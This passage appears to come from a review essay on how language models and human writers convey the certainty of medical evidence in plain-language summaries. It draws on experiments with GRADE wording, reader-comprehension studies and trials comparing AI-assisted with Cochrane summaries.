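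The researchers scored the models' choices from 0 to 1, giving higher scores for matching stronger phrases to higher numbers and for using all seven phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. The models mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were. Giving them the exact summary figures did not help, so they seem to have trouble with choosing the words rather than with the statistics.

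These scores probably understate the models' ability. The simulated predictions were all fairly precise, with standard deviations ranging from below 2 percentage points to at most about 7. Few people would describe any of them as "completely uncertain", but a model lost marks if it never used the phrase. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the predictions instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

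The test also concerned statistical uncertainty rather than certainty of evidence, and it gave the models no rule for matching words to numbers, whereas GRADE has such a rule. A model that has the rating "low" and the grid of standard sentences can look up "may" without judging how much doubt the word conveys. If a source has no rating, the model has to make that judgment, and it might use the same moderately cautious phrase for strong and weak evidence.

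### Evidence that conflicts with training

To preserve a source's rating of the evidence, a model has to follow the source even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. If a review finds only very weak evidence for a remedy that thousands of websites recommend, a model trained on those websites might make the evidence sound stronger than the review rated it.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this conflict in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They took 203 questions about treatments from Cochrane reviews, together with the reports of the relevant randomised trials. In both the questions and the reports, they replaced the treatment's name with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered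 whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the "treatment", or whether this was uncertain.

Without the trial reports, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the altered treatments than about the real ones. With the reports, they mostly gave the same answers for both. Even when told to be sceptical, every model answered "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often, on average, for the altered treatments than for the real ones. For dangerous substances, up to 80% of the models' written reasoning showed no sign that they had noticed anything wrong.

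This is mildly reassuring for summaries of rated reviews, because it suggests that prior beliefs rarely override the text. It also fits Belem and colleagues' finding that models were no more likely to strengthen claims they already treated as true. But Mo and colleagues excluded every question where the Cochrane answer was that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. Their results show that models follow the direction of a finding, but don't show that they preserve its certainty.

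The same deference to the text is a risk for a patient with a single trial report. A doctor would doubt a trial that found that bowling balls lower blood pressure. If a model accepts such a result, there is little reason to expect it to question a more plausible trial with subtler flaws, such as a small sample and many early dropouts.

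## What readers understand when certainty is stated

A summary can preserve the certainty of the evidence and still leave a patient with the wrong idea. "Probiotics may reduce diarrhoea" contains the right qualifier for low certainty, but the patient has to notice "may" and understand that it describes the strength of the evidence. Several randomised experiments show how often readers do this. People wrote all the texts, so the results concern the wording and not how well models handle it.

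### Plain wording and GRADE wording

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) ran parallel experiments in the United States and Norway, reported in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*. They summarised a real trial of whether wearing glasses protects people from COVID-19. The apparent benefit was small and its certainty was low.

Adults who did not regularly wear glasses each read one of six versions of the summary. Two versions described certainty in everyday phrases such as "not very confident", two used GRADE's terms and symbol, and two did not state it explicitly. One version in each pair also gave a margin of error. The researchers excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or turned out to wear glasses, which left 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians, or 71 to 101 people per version in each country.

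Readers had to say how sure they were about the effect of glasses, choosing one of four answers from "very sure" to "very unsure". The correct answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure". They also had to say whether they agreed that not enough is known to be sure about the effect, and the correct answer was to agree. The table gives the percentage who were right.

| Version | Level of certainty, US | Level of certainty, Norway | Not enough is known, US | Not enough is known, Norway |
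|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit statement | 21% | 43% | 67% | 81% |
| No explicit statement, margin of error | 22% | 46% | 67% | 83% |
| Plain wording | 37% | 53% | 89% | 82% |
| Plain wording, margin of error | 28% | 37% | 90% | 90% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% | 80% | 79% |
| GRADE wording, margin of error | 22% | 48% | 72% | 88% |

When no margin of error was given, plain wording roughly doubled the odds that readers would recognise that too little is known (odds ratio 2.05, confidence interval 1.17 to 3.57). The result for GRADE wording was inconclusive (1.34, 0.79 to 2.28). The figure of 2.05 combines an odds ratio of 3.86 in the US with one of 1.02 in Norway, where 81% of readers agreed that too little is known even without an explicit statement.

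Far fewer readers could identify the level of certainty. Plain wording helped here too (odds ratio 1.82, 1.16 to 2.88), but only one of the twelve groups scored above half. Readers can more easily recognise that too little is known, because anyone sceptical of health news will agree. Identifying the right level is closer to what the test of preservation requires.

Holst and colleagues conclude that plain wording helped and GRADE wording did not, but this doesn't show that plain wording is better. The two confidence intervals overlap widely, and the American groups differed by only four percentage points on the level of certainty. They also say in the abstract that plain wording improved understanding of harms, although neither wording made a clear difference there.

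Even the versions with no explicit statement of certainty contained qualifiers. They used "probably" when describing glasses as not causing important harms, and apparently used "may" for the benefit, since the researchers suggest that translating "may" as "can possibly" raised the Norwegian scores. If so, the American result is discouraging for GRADE's standard sentences, because with "may" as the main clue, only about one reader in five identified the level of certainty, no better than guessing among four answers.

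Prior beliefs can also outweigh a statement of certainty. The evidence that glasses cause no important harm was of moderate certainty, but only 31% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians chose the matching answer. About a third of Norwegians were very sure, perhaps because they could not imagine how glasses would hurt anyone. The Norwegian translation had left out the explanation that reduced vision could lead to a fall.

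Among readers who saw the margin of error, 27% understood that glasses might reduce the risk a little or increase it a little, compared with 2% of the others. But the margin also made some readers of the plain version too doubtful, and they answered "very unsure". Holst and colleagues suggest that it gave these readers a second reason for doubt, in addition to the study's limitations, when the benefit was already small. Accurate information about statistical uncertainty can therefore make a correct statement of certainty harder to interpret.

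Readers were poor judges of their own understanding. About 75% of Americans and 58% of Norwegians felt they had made an informed decision. The scoring was also imperfect. The question was about readers' own confidence, so someone who understood the summary but had other reasons to doubt it could answer "very unsure" and be marked wrong.

### From "show" to "may"

An earlier German experiment found that changes in wording had even less effect. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) asked 1,633 adults to imagine that they had tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears, and that several treatments had failed. Each person read one of eight summaries about a fictitious drug, Oroxil. All eight gave the same numbers for how well the drug worked.

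The most confident version stated that studies "show" that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus. The other seven stated that studies "indicate" that it "may". Six of those seven added that nobody could yet fully judge its pros and cons, and five gave specific reasons. This is how readers of five of the versions judged the drug:

| Version | Benefit proven | Possible benefit | Benefit unclear | Benefit unlikely or none |
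|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies "show" | 15% | 52% | 28% | 5% |
| Studies "indicate" that it "may" | 11% | 51% | 29% | 9% |
| "May", and the studies were small | 8% | 52% | 31% | 8% |
| "May", small studies, and some unpublished | 9% | 56% | 29% | 6% |
| "May", small studies, some unpublished, and participants unlike most patients | 6% | 47% | 37% | 10% |

Changing "show" to "may" made no significant difference. Among readers of the confident version, 85% chose a weaker answer than the text supported. Three reasons for doubt lowered belief in the drug compared with two, but not significantly compared with one, so it isn't clear that more reasons create more doubt. When the only stated reason was that the manufacturer had not published all its studies, 12% of readers still thought the benefit was proven. The average intention to take the drug ranged only from 3.20 to 3.34 on a five-point scale.

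Büchter and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the public does not distinguish the quality of the evidence from the size of the effect. The numbers in the summary may have drawn attention away from the qualifiers, and the reasons for doubt came near the end. The experiment did not test these explanations. The scenario may also have influenced the answers, because people who imagine that every other treatment has failed have little reason to turn down a drug that might help.

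### Labels, trust and intentions

Readers seem to notice an explicit label more than a change of verb. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) adapted a *Lancet* graphic about eye protection and COVID-19. The graphic gave the chance of infection or transmission as 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it.

In the first experiment, 949 Americans saw this graphic with a label that rated the evidence as either low or high. On seven-point scales, those who saw "low" found the information less trustworthy (4.11 versus 4.74) and thought eye protection less effective (4.16 versus 4.64). They were also less inclined to wear it (3.47 versus 3.85). Whether the label said "quality of evidence" or "certainty of evidence" made no difference to these ratings, though readers found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

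A second experiment with 1,191 Americans added a version without a label:

| Label | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness | Intention to wear eye protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| None | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| High | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |

Compared with no label, a "low" label reduced trust by a quarter of a standard deviation and perceived effectiveness by about a fifth. Intentions did not differ significantly this time, so the evidence that a label changes behaviour is weaker than the evidence that it changes trust.

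Three of the same researchers later reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive messages, adapted from official sources, with balanced versions. The balanced messages left the choice to the reader, covered drawbacks as well as benefits, disclosed uncertainties, described the quality of the evidence and corrected likely misunderstandings.

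Among 1,959 British adults who read about COVID-19 vaccines, trust in the information was about the same for the balanced message (5.39 out of 7) and the persuasive one (5.28). Among 1,034 who read about building a nuclear power plant, trust was slightly higher for the balanced message (4.92 compared with 4.70) and for its producers (4.63 compared with 4.35). The balanced messages did best among readers who started with doubts about vaccines or nuclear power. Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ between readers of the two vaccine messages, but readers of the persuasive message about the power plant were more supportive of building it.

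The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Schneider and colleagues attached "low" to the main finding and changed nothing else. Kerr and colleagues changed five things at once, and the only claim they described as low quality was an estimate of how many jobs the power plant would create. In their vaccine message, they attributed the figures to clinical trials, which probably made the evidence sound strong. Readers may well appreciate openness in general but still lose trust in a finding when they learn the evidence for it is weak.

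The experiments with labels are closer to the situation of a patient reading about a treatment with low-certainty evidence, and the title of the 2022 paper is broader than its results. But lower trust in a weak finding doesn't mean that communication failed, because participants rated how accurate and reliable the information was, and estimates from weak studies are less reliable.

It would be more worrying if readers stopped trusting the doctor or publisher who admitted that the evidence was weak. Kerr and colleagues found no sign of this overall, and Schneider and colleagues did not include it among their main measures. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* describes evidence that admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent. According to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, people sometimes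 think less of advisers who say "probably", though such effects on trust appear relatively small.

### What readers assume when certainty is missing

The graphic without a label is the best evidence here on how readers respond when a model drops a rating. Readers trusted it significantly more than the one labelled "low" and about as much as the one labelled "high". Schneider and colleagues conclude that people responded to unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. They also suggest that readers may assume middling quality and react more strongly to a low rating than to a high one. The scores fit both explanations, and in either case readers trust a weak finding more without its rating.

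Numbers may add to this impression. Büchter and colleagues cite a focus group study of a decision aid for women with breast cancer and a BRCA gene mutation. The women thought people would automatically assume that data in numbers and graphs were of sufficient quality. A summary that gives the exact percentages from the probiotics trials without a qualifier could have the same effect.

Readers still doubt some claims when certainty is not stated, however. Average trust in the unlabelled graphic was only 4.48 out of 7. In the American experiment on glasses, two-thirds of readers agreed that too little was known even when the summary did not explicitly state how certain the evidence was. Readers' assumptions probably depend on how plausible the claim is, and the idea that glasses protect against a virus invites more doubt than most claims about a drug.

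### Reading "low certainty" as "does not work"

When certainty is low, the true effect could be smaller than the estimate, larger or absent, and some specialists worry that readers will conclude there is no effect. *Co-design workshops to develop evidence synthesis summary formats* (Murray, Magendran and colleagues, 2024) quotes a participant who warned that people can misinterpret GRADE this way, and that very low certainty "doesn't necessarily mean it doesn't work". One participant's warning doesn't show how often this happens.

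Brown University (2011) describes related experiments in which people given weak evidence for a prediction sometimes thought it less likely than people given no evidence. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) suggest this happens because listeners may infer that a speaker who wants to persuade but offers only a weak argument has no better one. A patient could reason the same way about a leaflet that promotes a treatment but mentions only a single small trial.

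Few readers in the experiments on health information went that far. With the "low" label, the average rating of eye protection was still slightly above the middle of the scale. No more than 10% of any group thought Oroxil was unlikely to help or definitely did not help. Holst and colleagues found that neither plain nor GRADE wording affected the perceived benefit of glasses. However, none of these experiments included a group that saw no evidence, so they could not detect the effect the psychologists described.

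A modest drop in perceived effectiveness is reasonable if trials have flaws that tend to exaggerate benefits, because the true effect is then probably smaller than the estimate. But readers are mistaken if they treat doubt about a benefit as evidence against it. They might conclude, for example, that free cataract surgery does not increase uptake, although the trial pointed to an increase.

### The argument for leaving certainty out

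If readers misunderstand statements of certainty, perhaps patient information would be better without them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* notes that some researchers and communicators fear that disclosing uncertainty makes them and their information seem less trustworthy. The full argument has four premises:

1. Most readers misunderstand statements of certainty.
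2. These statements make readers less willing to trust a finding or act on it.
3. Patients are worse off as a result.
4. Leaving the statements out misleads nobody, because everything that remains is true.

Readers misunderstand most of the wordings tested so far. In *Evidence-based health information from the users' perspective*, German test readers reacted to weak evidence with incomprehension, disillusionment and even mistrust. One asked why the text included unconvincing results from so few participants, and another found the information worthless for a patient. These problems are a reason to improve the wording. With plain phrases, 89% of American readers recognised that too little was known about glasses, up from 67%. Büchter and colleagues, whose own results were among the most disappointing, explicitly say that those results are not a reason to withhold uncertainty.

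The evidence is mixed on whether explicit statements of certainty make readers less willing to act on a finding. Among Norwegians who read the basic summary about glasses, 23% said they would probably wear or recommend them during a surge of COVID-19. Three of the versions with an explicit statement of certainty reduced that share by 14 to 19 percentage points. In the US, the share was 36%, and it fell by about 21 points when readers saw both a statement of certainty and a margin of error. Intentions fell in only one of the two experiments on eye protection, and they hardly changed in the one on tinnitus.

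The first two premises also conflict somewhat, because a statement that readers ignore cannot discourage them. Both can be true if readers notice the doubt but exaggerate it, as some did when they saw the margin of error.

The claim that patients are worse off is the weakest part of the argument. It depends on the treatment benefiting them, which low-certainty evidence leaves open. If the treatment has side effects or costs money, a patient who turns it down after learning how weak the evidence is may have made a good decision.

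The claim is more plausible for a treatment like prompt antibiotics for sepsis, which doctors have good reason to recommend despite low-certainty evidence. Even then, a writer can state the certainty and explain the recommendation. Schneider and colleagues suggest that such an explanation might soften readers' reaction to a low rating, but they did not test this.

If readers treat an unlabelled finding much like a high-certainty one, leaving out the certainty changes what they believe, even though every remaining sentence is true. This undermines informed consent, because a patient who agrees to an operation that "reduces pain" has not agreed to one that "may reduce pain". Kerr and colleagues point out that the law often requires doctors to inform patients fully about the risks and benefits of treatments. Schneider and colleagues consider it vital to disclose the quality of the evidence for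 individual medical decisions. They acknowledge that public health authorities may aim to persuade, but warn that people could see silence about weak evidence as a violation of their autonomy.

Failing to state certainty can also reduce trust later. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* describes how authorities changed their COVID-19 advice without always explaining why, and some people found the messages untruthful and inconsistent. The article's claim that openness about certainty does not undermine public trust is too general, given how readers reacted to the "low" label.

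The appeal to consent also has a limit, because consent depends on what patients understand, and printing "low-certainty evidence" does little to inform people who cannot interpret it. As a compromise, Büchter and colleagues propose presenting an effect only when its certainty is at least moderate and calling anything weaker "unclear". They note that readers in an earlier study of Cochrane summaries ignored or merged the four levels of certainty anyway.

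A simpler scale that merged low and very low certainty would be honest and easy to read, but it would put free cataract surgery, which was tested in a randomised trial, in the same category as treatments with almost no usable evidence. A publisher could reasonably adopt this scale for all its summaries and explain it to readers, but a model that did so on its own would not be preserving the certainty of the evidence, because readers could no longer tell low from very low.

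### Keeping the words but losing the meaning

The test of preservation assumes that readers know the GRADE grid, but most readers in these experiments evidently did not. An editor can check the wording by comparing the summary with its source, but has to ask readers what they understood.

With plain wording about glasses, 37% of readers in the US and 53% in Norway chose the right level of certainty. Because some would have chosen it anyway, the gain from the wording was smaller, about 16 percentage points in the US and 10 in Norway, and the Norwegian gain could be due to chance.

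A fair test also needs findings with different levels of certainty, because a reader who doubts everything will judge weak evidence well but strong evidence badly. The test should show whether readers respond differently to the two. Changing "show" to "may" in the tinnitus summary lowered the share of readers who thought the benefit was proven by only four percentage points. Changing the certainty label on the eye protection finding from "high" to "low" reduced trust by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. These results favour naming the level of certainty over relying on a verb, although the experiments differed in country, topic and format.

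Questions that test understanding should not repeat the summary's phrases. Büchter and colleagues suspect that an earlier trial of a Cochrane format overestimated understanding because readers could match catchphrases in the text to the answers. For example, a reader could choose "may reduce" because the phrase appeared in the summary, without knowing how sure the researchers were.

These results show that counting the hedges a model drops, as some studies do, does not measure how many patients come to believe something different. If a model had changed "may" to "show" in the summary about Oroxil, readers' beliefs would hardly have changed on average. The stronger sentence would still be wrong, and it would mislead a reader who knows GRADE wording.

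## Model-written and human-written summaries compared

Readers often misunderstand statements of certainty even when people write them, so a fair evaluation of a model's summary compares it with a human one. Most researchers making this comparison used Cochrane reviews, because each already has a published plain language summary. The models usually did at least as well as the human authors. But none of the researchers mainly aimed to measure whether summaries preserved certainty, and the published summaries are a weak standard.

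### The human baseline

Mijatović found that few Cochrane summaries reach a firm conclusion. Banić, Fidahić and colleagues (2022), in *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries*, had already sorted 4,360 summaries, apparently much the same set, into finer categories. Of these, 30% contained no opinion about the treatment, 23% had an unclear conclusion, such as only that more research was needed, and 10% covered reviews that had found no eligible trials. Summaries without an opinion became more common over the years, and the pattern differed little between medical fields.

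Banić and colleagues reported that 80% of the summaries had no conclusive message, and later researchers have repeated that figure. The study's own counts give 90%, since only 425 of the 4,360 summaries had a conclusive message.

Banić and colleagues don't object to an inconclusive summary if it reflects its review accurately. They criticize only summaries that give no opinion or no clear message, which made up 53% of the total. Such a summary fails to preserve the certainty of the evidence if the review rated it. However, the raters classified the summaries without comparing them with the reviews, so the study doesn't show how many of the 53% omitted a rating. Some may have correctly described very uncertain evidence.

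The summaries were also hard to read. The typical one required 14.9 years of education according to the SMOG formula, or almost three years beyond American high school. Cochrane's standards call for text that most people without a university education can understand. Summaries published after those standards came into use were only slightly more readable.

Matching this baseline does not show that a model preserves certainty. The baseline is also dated, because it ends in February 2019 and Cochrane issued a new template for its summaries in 2022.

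### Scores from Cochrane editors

Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, used more recent summaries. In December 2024, they took 18 of the newest Cochrane reviews of treatments and gave GPT-4o the abstract of each, with a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance. They kept the model's first answer, including any errors. Two Cochrane editors and two lay readers then assessed each of the 36 summaries without knowing whether GPT-4o or human researchers had written it.

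The assessors preferred the model's text. On scales from 1 to 10, its median scores were 9 for information, 10 for readability and 9 for level of detail, while the published summaries scored 8 on all three. Assessors considered GPT-4o's summary good enough to submit with the review in 64% of cases, and the human one in 36%. Both sets were difficult to read by formula, though, with a median Flesch score of 43, a level suited to college graduates.

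The two editors also checked each summary against ten items from Cochrane's guidance. These are the shares of their assessments in which a summary met six of the items:

| Item | GPT-4o | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the template | 100% | 83% |
| Has satisfactory key messages | 89% | 69% |
| Summarises the results sufficiently | 94% | 61% |
| Describes the limitations of the evidence sufficiently | 64% | 36% |
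| Reports how current the evidence is | 97% | 100% |
| Uses everyday language without jargon | 75% | 61% |

Both the model and the human authors did worst on limitations. GPT-4o did better than the human authors there, passing 23 of 36 assessments compared with 13 of 36, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.018). But the 36 assessments in each group came from two editors scoring the same 18 summaries. The test treated these assessments as independent, so it probably overstated the strength of the evidence for a difference.

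The two editors were also co-authors of the study. They are unlikely to have favoured the model by recognising its style, because assessors correctly identified GPT-4o's text only 20% of the time. A bigger problem is that the prompt and the checklist came from the same guidance, so GPT-4o was in effect given the criteria used to assess it. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues could not tell whether the human writers had followed that guidance, and they recommend that future studies give human writers the same instructions as the model.

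The checklist also had an item on limitations but none on whether the wording matched the reviewers' certainty rating. A summary of the cataract review might pass the limitations item by explaining that the evidence came from a single trial in rural China, yet still overstate the certainty by two levels by saying that free surgery "increases" uptake. A summary that correctly used "may increase" could fail the item if it gave no reason for the doubt.

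The result also depends on a carefully tuned prompt, which a patient who pastes an abstract into a chatbot does not have. With earlier versions of the prompt, GPT-4o invented content, left things out or changed the meaning. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues cite an Argentine study in which ChatGPT's summaries were about as readable as the human ones, but their content was not good enough. They suggest that their own longer prompt explains why their summaries were better.

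The comparison also depends on who the human writers are. ChatGPT-4o scored higher than Cochrane authors on this checklist, but it broadened conclusions more often than the specialists who write for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Still, many review authors find it difficult to write for the public, so a model may look better beside them than beside professional summarisers.

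### Whether the model changed the conclusion

Editors' scores cannot show whether a model changed a review's conclusions. In *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025) checked this for 275 Cochrane reviews of cancer treatments. They gave GPT-4 each abstract and asked for a summary with a SMOG index of 6, which corresponds to the sixth grade, then asked it to make that summary more emotional. In a new chat, they asked it to rewrite the abstract more simply for a lay audience, without setting a reading level.

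| Median | Published summary | SMOG index of 6 | More emotional | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 364 | 240 | 285 | 273 |
| SMOG index (years of education) | 13.1 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 8.7 |
| Confident tone, 0 to 100 | 50.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| Positive emotional tone, 0 to 100 | 22.1 | 54.8 | 63.9 | 54.4 |

All three versions were shorter and easier to read than the published summaries, but none reached the sixth-grade target. The reading level of the published summaries depends on the software used to measure it. Banić and colleagues used a different program and got a median of 15.0 for Cochrane's cancer summaries from the same period, almost two years higher.

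Šuto Pavičić and colleagues classed each model-written summary as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear about whether the treatment was effective and safe. The categories matched those of the original abstracts for all three prompts.

This is good evidence against gross errors. If GPT-4 had often presented weak evidence for a cancer drug as proof that it works, the categories would have changed. But the categories are too coarse to detect many smaller changes in certainty. High and moderate certainty both count as conclusive, so a model could change "probably reduces" to "reduces" without affecting the result. A summary could also count as inconclusive because it ended with a call for more research, so the category might stay the same if a model kept that ending but dropped "may" from the main finding.

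Each summary also received only one category, although reviewers rate each outcome separately. One researcher both ran the prompts and classified the output, and a second checked a random 10%, with high agreement. Belem and colleagues, who compared texts sentence by sentence, found that models often changed the certainty of scientific claims. Both findings can be true, because many sentences can become firmer without changing the overall verdict.

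The software's measure of confident tone, called "clout", rose from 50.0 in the published summaries to between 67.2 and 80.3 in GPT-4's. Higher scores mean that a text sounds more expert and certain. The software only counts types of words, so the increase doesn't prove that GPT-4 overstated any finding. But a more confident tone could make a weak finding sound more convincing, even if GPT-4 kept every "may". Šuto Pavičić and colleagues note that such language could affect how much readers believe the information, though they present this mainly as an advantage.

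### A trial of readers' understanding

*Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of HIET-1, a trial run from the University of Galway that tested what readers understood. In September 2025, the researchers recruited 465 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half read the published summaries of three Cochrane reviews, and half read AI-assisted summaries of the same reviews.

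"AI-assisted" is an important qualification because the process included human review. In a protocol with the same title, Devane, Pope and colleagues (2025) planned for a language model to draft each text from a prompt that required it to state the certainty of the evidence. Two experts would check the draft and request up to three rounds of changes. An expert would then edit the text, verifying among other things how it presented uncertainties and limitations, and a member of the public would review it for clarity. In the trial itself, the researchers used ChatGPT and corrected numerical errors before any participant saw the summaries.

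Readers understood the two kinds of summary equally well. The average comprehension score was 88.9% for the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0% for the human ones, a difference of −0.03 percentage points before rounding (confidence interval −1.9 to 2.0). Trust was also similar, at 3.98 and 3.91 out of 5. About 56% of readers of the AI-assisted summaries thought that AI had helped to write them, and 55% of readers of the human summaries thought the same.

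The average reading level was grade 8.2 for the AI-assisted summaries and 8.4 for the human ones. The researchers still could not rule out that AI-assisted summaries are generally more than one grade harder, because three texts on each side are too few for a precise comparison.

Experts also assessed the quality and safety of all the summaries, and every one met the standards set in advance. The safety criteria included whether a summary was consistent with the review and presented limitations and uncertainties appropriately. ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, describes checking the AI-assisted summaries against the human ones, which would have treated the human text as correct. The later protocol improved on this by having experts compare every statement in both sets of summaries with the full review.

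This expert check is more relevant to certainty than the comprehension score, although it covered only six texts. The human summaries all passed it too, whereas the editors in the Danish study found the limitations adequately described in only 36% of their assessments of human-written text. Either the human summaries of the three Galway reviews were unusually good or the safety criteria were easier to meet.

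### What "non-inferior" means for certainty

Devane and colleagues concluded that the AI-assisted summaries were non-inferior. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers test whether a new option is worse than the existing one by more than a margin they chose beforehand. Here the margin for comprehension was 10 percentage points.

Readers answered ten multiple-choice questions about each summary. According to ISRCTN, two covered the health problem, two the review's aims and methods, three its results, one the main limitations, one how current the evidence was and one how strong it was. Understanding of certainty therefore made up a tenth of the score.

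Suppose that 70% of people who read the human summaries answered the question on strength correctly, that nobody who read the AI-assisted ones did, and that the groups did equally well on everything else. The average score would fall by only 7 points:

> (70 − 0) ÷ 10 questions = 7 percentage points

The trial's confidence interval extended about 2 points on either side of the estimate. With that precision, these are the results for three invented cases, all with 70% correct answers in the human group:

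| Correct answers about strength, AI-assisted group | Fall in average score | Approximate interval for the difference | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 points | −2 to 2 | Yes |
| 25% | 4.5 points | −6.5 to −2.5 | Yes |
| 0% | 7 points | −9 to −5 | Yes |

The middle row shows the expected result if readers learned nothing about certainty and guessed among the four answers. Readers would score near zero only if the text misled them, for example by stating that a treatment "reduces" an outcome when the evidence was weak. The AI-assisted summaries would count as non-inferior in every case.

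The result was much better than the margin required, so a complete failure on certainty is very unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. If the groups did equally well on the other nine questions, the lower end of the confidence interval, −1.9 points, would correspond to a gap of 19 points on the question about certainty. The gap could be even larger if readers of the AI-assisted summaries did better on the other questions. If they scored 3 points higher on each of those nine, an equal average would mean that they scored 27 points lower on certainty.

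Averaging across the three reviews further reduces an error's effect on the score. The researchers planned to choose reviews with different levels of certainty, and a model might overstate only the weakest evidence. If the extreme case in the table applied to only one of the three reviews, the average score would fall by 2.3 points.

The trial's abstract gives the overall average but not the score for the question about strength. The researchers planned to publish participants' responses, which would let anyone compare the groups on that question for each review. An average of 89% also suggests that the questions were fairly easy. In the experiments on certainty wording, only about half of readers in the best group identified the correct level of certainty.

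The non-inferiority rule has a separate flaw. In both the protocol and the results, the test is whether the upper end of the confidence interval is below +10 points. It should be whether the lower end is above −10, because the difference is the AI-assisted score minus the human score, and higher scores are better. Taken literally, the published rule would let AI-assisted summaries pass even if readers scored 50 points lower on them. The mistake does not change the conclusion, because the interval of −1.9 to 2.0 meets both conditions.

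### Breast cancer patients in Split

The people in HIET-1 had no particular reason to care about the treatments they read about. Researchers at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia instead tested 133 women with breast cancer that had not spread to other parts of the body. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they randomly assigned 67 to read Cochrane's original Croatian summaries and 66 to read versions written by GPT-4o. Each woman read about exercise during treatment and psychological therapies.

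The main outcome was how strongly the patients intended to follow what they had read, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured trust, clarity, comprehension and confidence in the decision. The comprehension test had five questions on the benefits, the risks and the quality of the evidence, according to *Effectiveness of Original vs. AI-Generated Plain Language Summaries of Systematic Reviews*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration.

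Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of these outcomes. A further analysis, which the researchers had not planned before the trial, supported the summaries being equivalent for intention, comprehension, trust and clarity, but not for confidence.

Having GPT-4o write the summary also affected intention, comprehension and confidence differently for exercise than for psychological therapies. An overall result of no difference can therefore hide that a model did better than the human author on one review and worse on another. The clearest difference was in confidence, which was significantly higher among patients who read GPT-4o's summary of psychological therapies than among those who read the original.

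Greater confidence is good if it reflects a better understanding of the evidence rather than a failure to notice its weaknesses. The comprehension score does not show which happened, because it combines questions about the quality of the evidence with questions about benefits and risks. The more confident tone that Šuto Pavičić and colleagues measured in GPT-4's summaries may explain the patients' greater confidence, but the trial did not test this. With several outcomes and two topics, a single significant difference could also be due to chance.

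A stated intention also does not show what patients later did. A woman in the clinic could rate her intention to exercise at 80 out of 100 and never start. The researchers call for studies that measure behaviour over a longer term.

### What the trials leave untested

None of these studies followed patients through a real treatment decision, in which a doctor's advice, side effects and cost also matter. The topics in Split were also fairly low-risk, since overstating the evidence for exercise is less dangerous than overstating it for a toxic drug or an operation.

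HIET-1 shows what a model and several careful people can produce together, but not what a patient gets from a chatbot. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues used unedited text, but they asked lay assessors for their opinions of it and did not test whether they understood it. They advise authors to regenerate or edit a summary until it is appropriate. Someone who knows the review can do this, but a patient who cannot read the original has no way to tell which version is right.

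People with low literacy are also largely missing from these studies. HIET-1 accepted only adults who rated their English reading at 7 or more out of 10, and it required them to complete a long online survey. The lay assessors in the Danish study could read medical summaries in English, which was not their first language. Both groups probably notice qualifiers more often than the readers who most need a plain summary.

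The models are also out of date. The Danish and Croatian studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and HIET-1 used the version of ChatGPT available in 2025. Newer models might do better, but Belem and colleagues still found frequent changes in certainty when they tested models from 2026.

Newer trials are closer to real care, mostly using documents about a patient's own case. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two trials in a neurosurgery department in Dresden. Before seeing a doctor, patients would receive a plain-language version of their medical documents, written by a model and medically checked. *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026) reports that patients who received AI-generated summaries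 before neurosurgical consultations rated the interactions more highly.

*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* describes two studies, one with the general public and one with healthcare students. In both, participants understood the AI-generated letter better and were more satisfied with it. These results suggest that models can make medical documents clearer. But a discharge letter mainly covers what happened and what to do next, so patients can understand it without judging the strength of a body of research.

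Another trial, registered with ISRCTN, compares AI-assisted and human-made podcasts based on Cochrane's plain language summaries. Listeners cannot easily go back to check a qualifier, so a spoken "may" could be easier to miss than a printed one. As in HIET-1, however, people will help produce the AI-assisted version.

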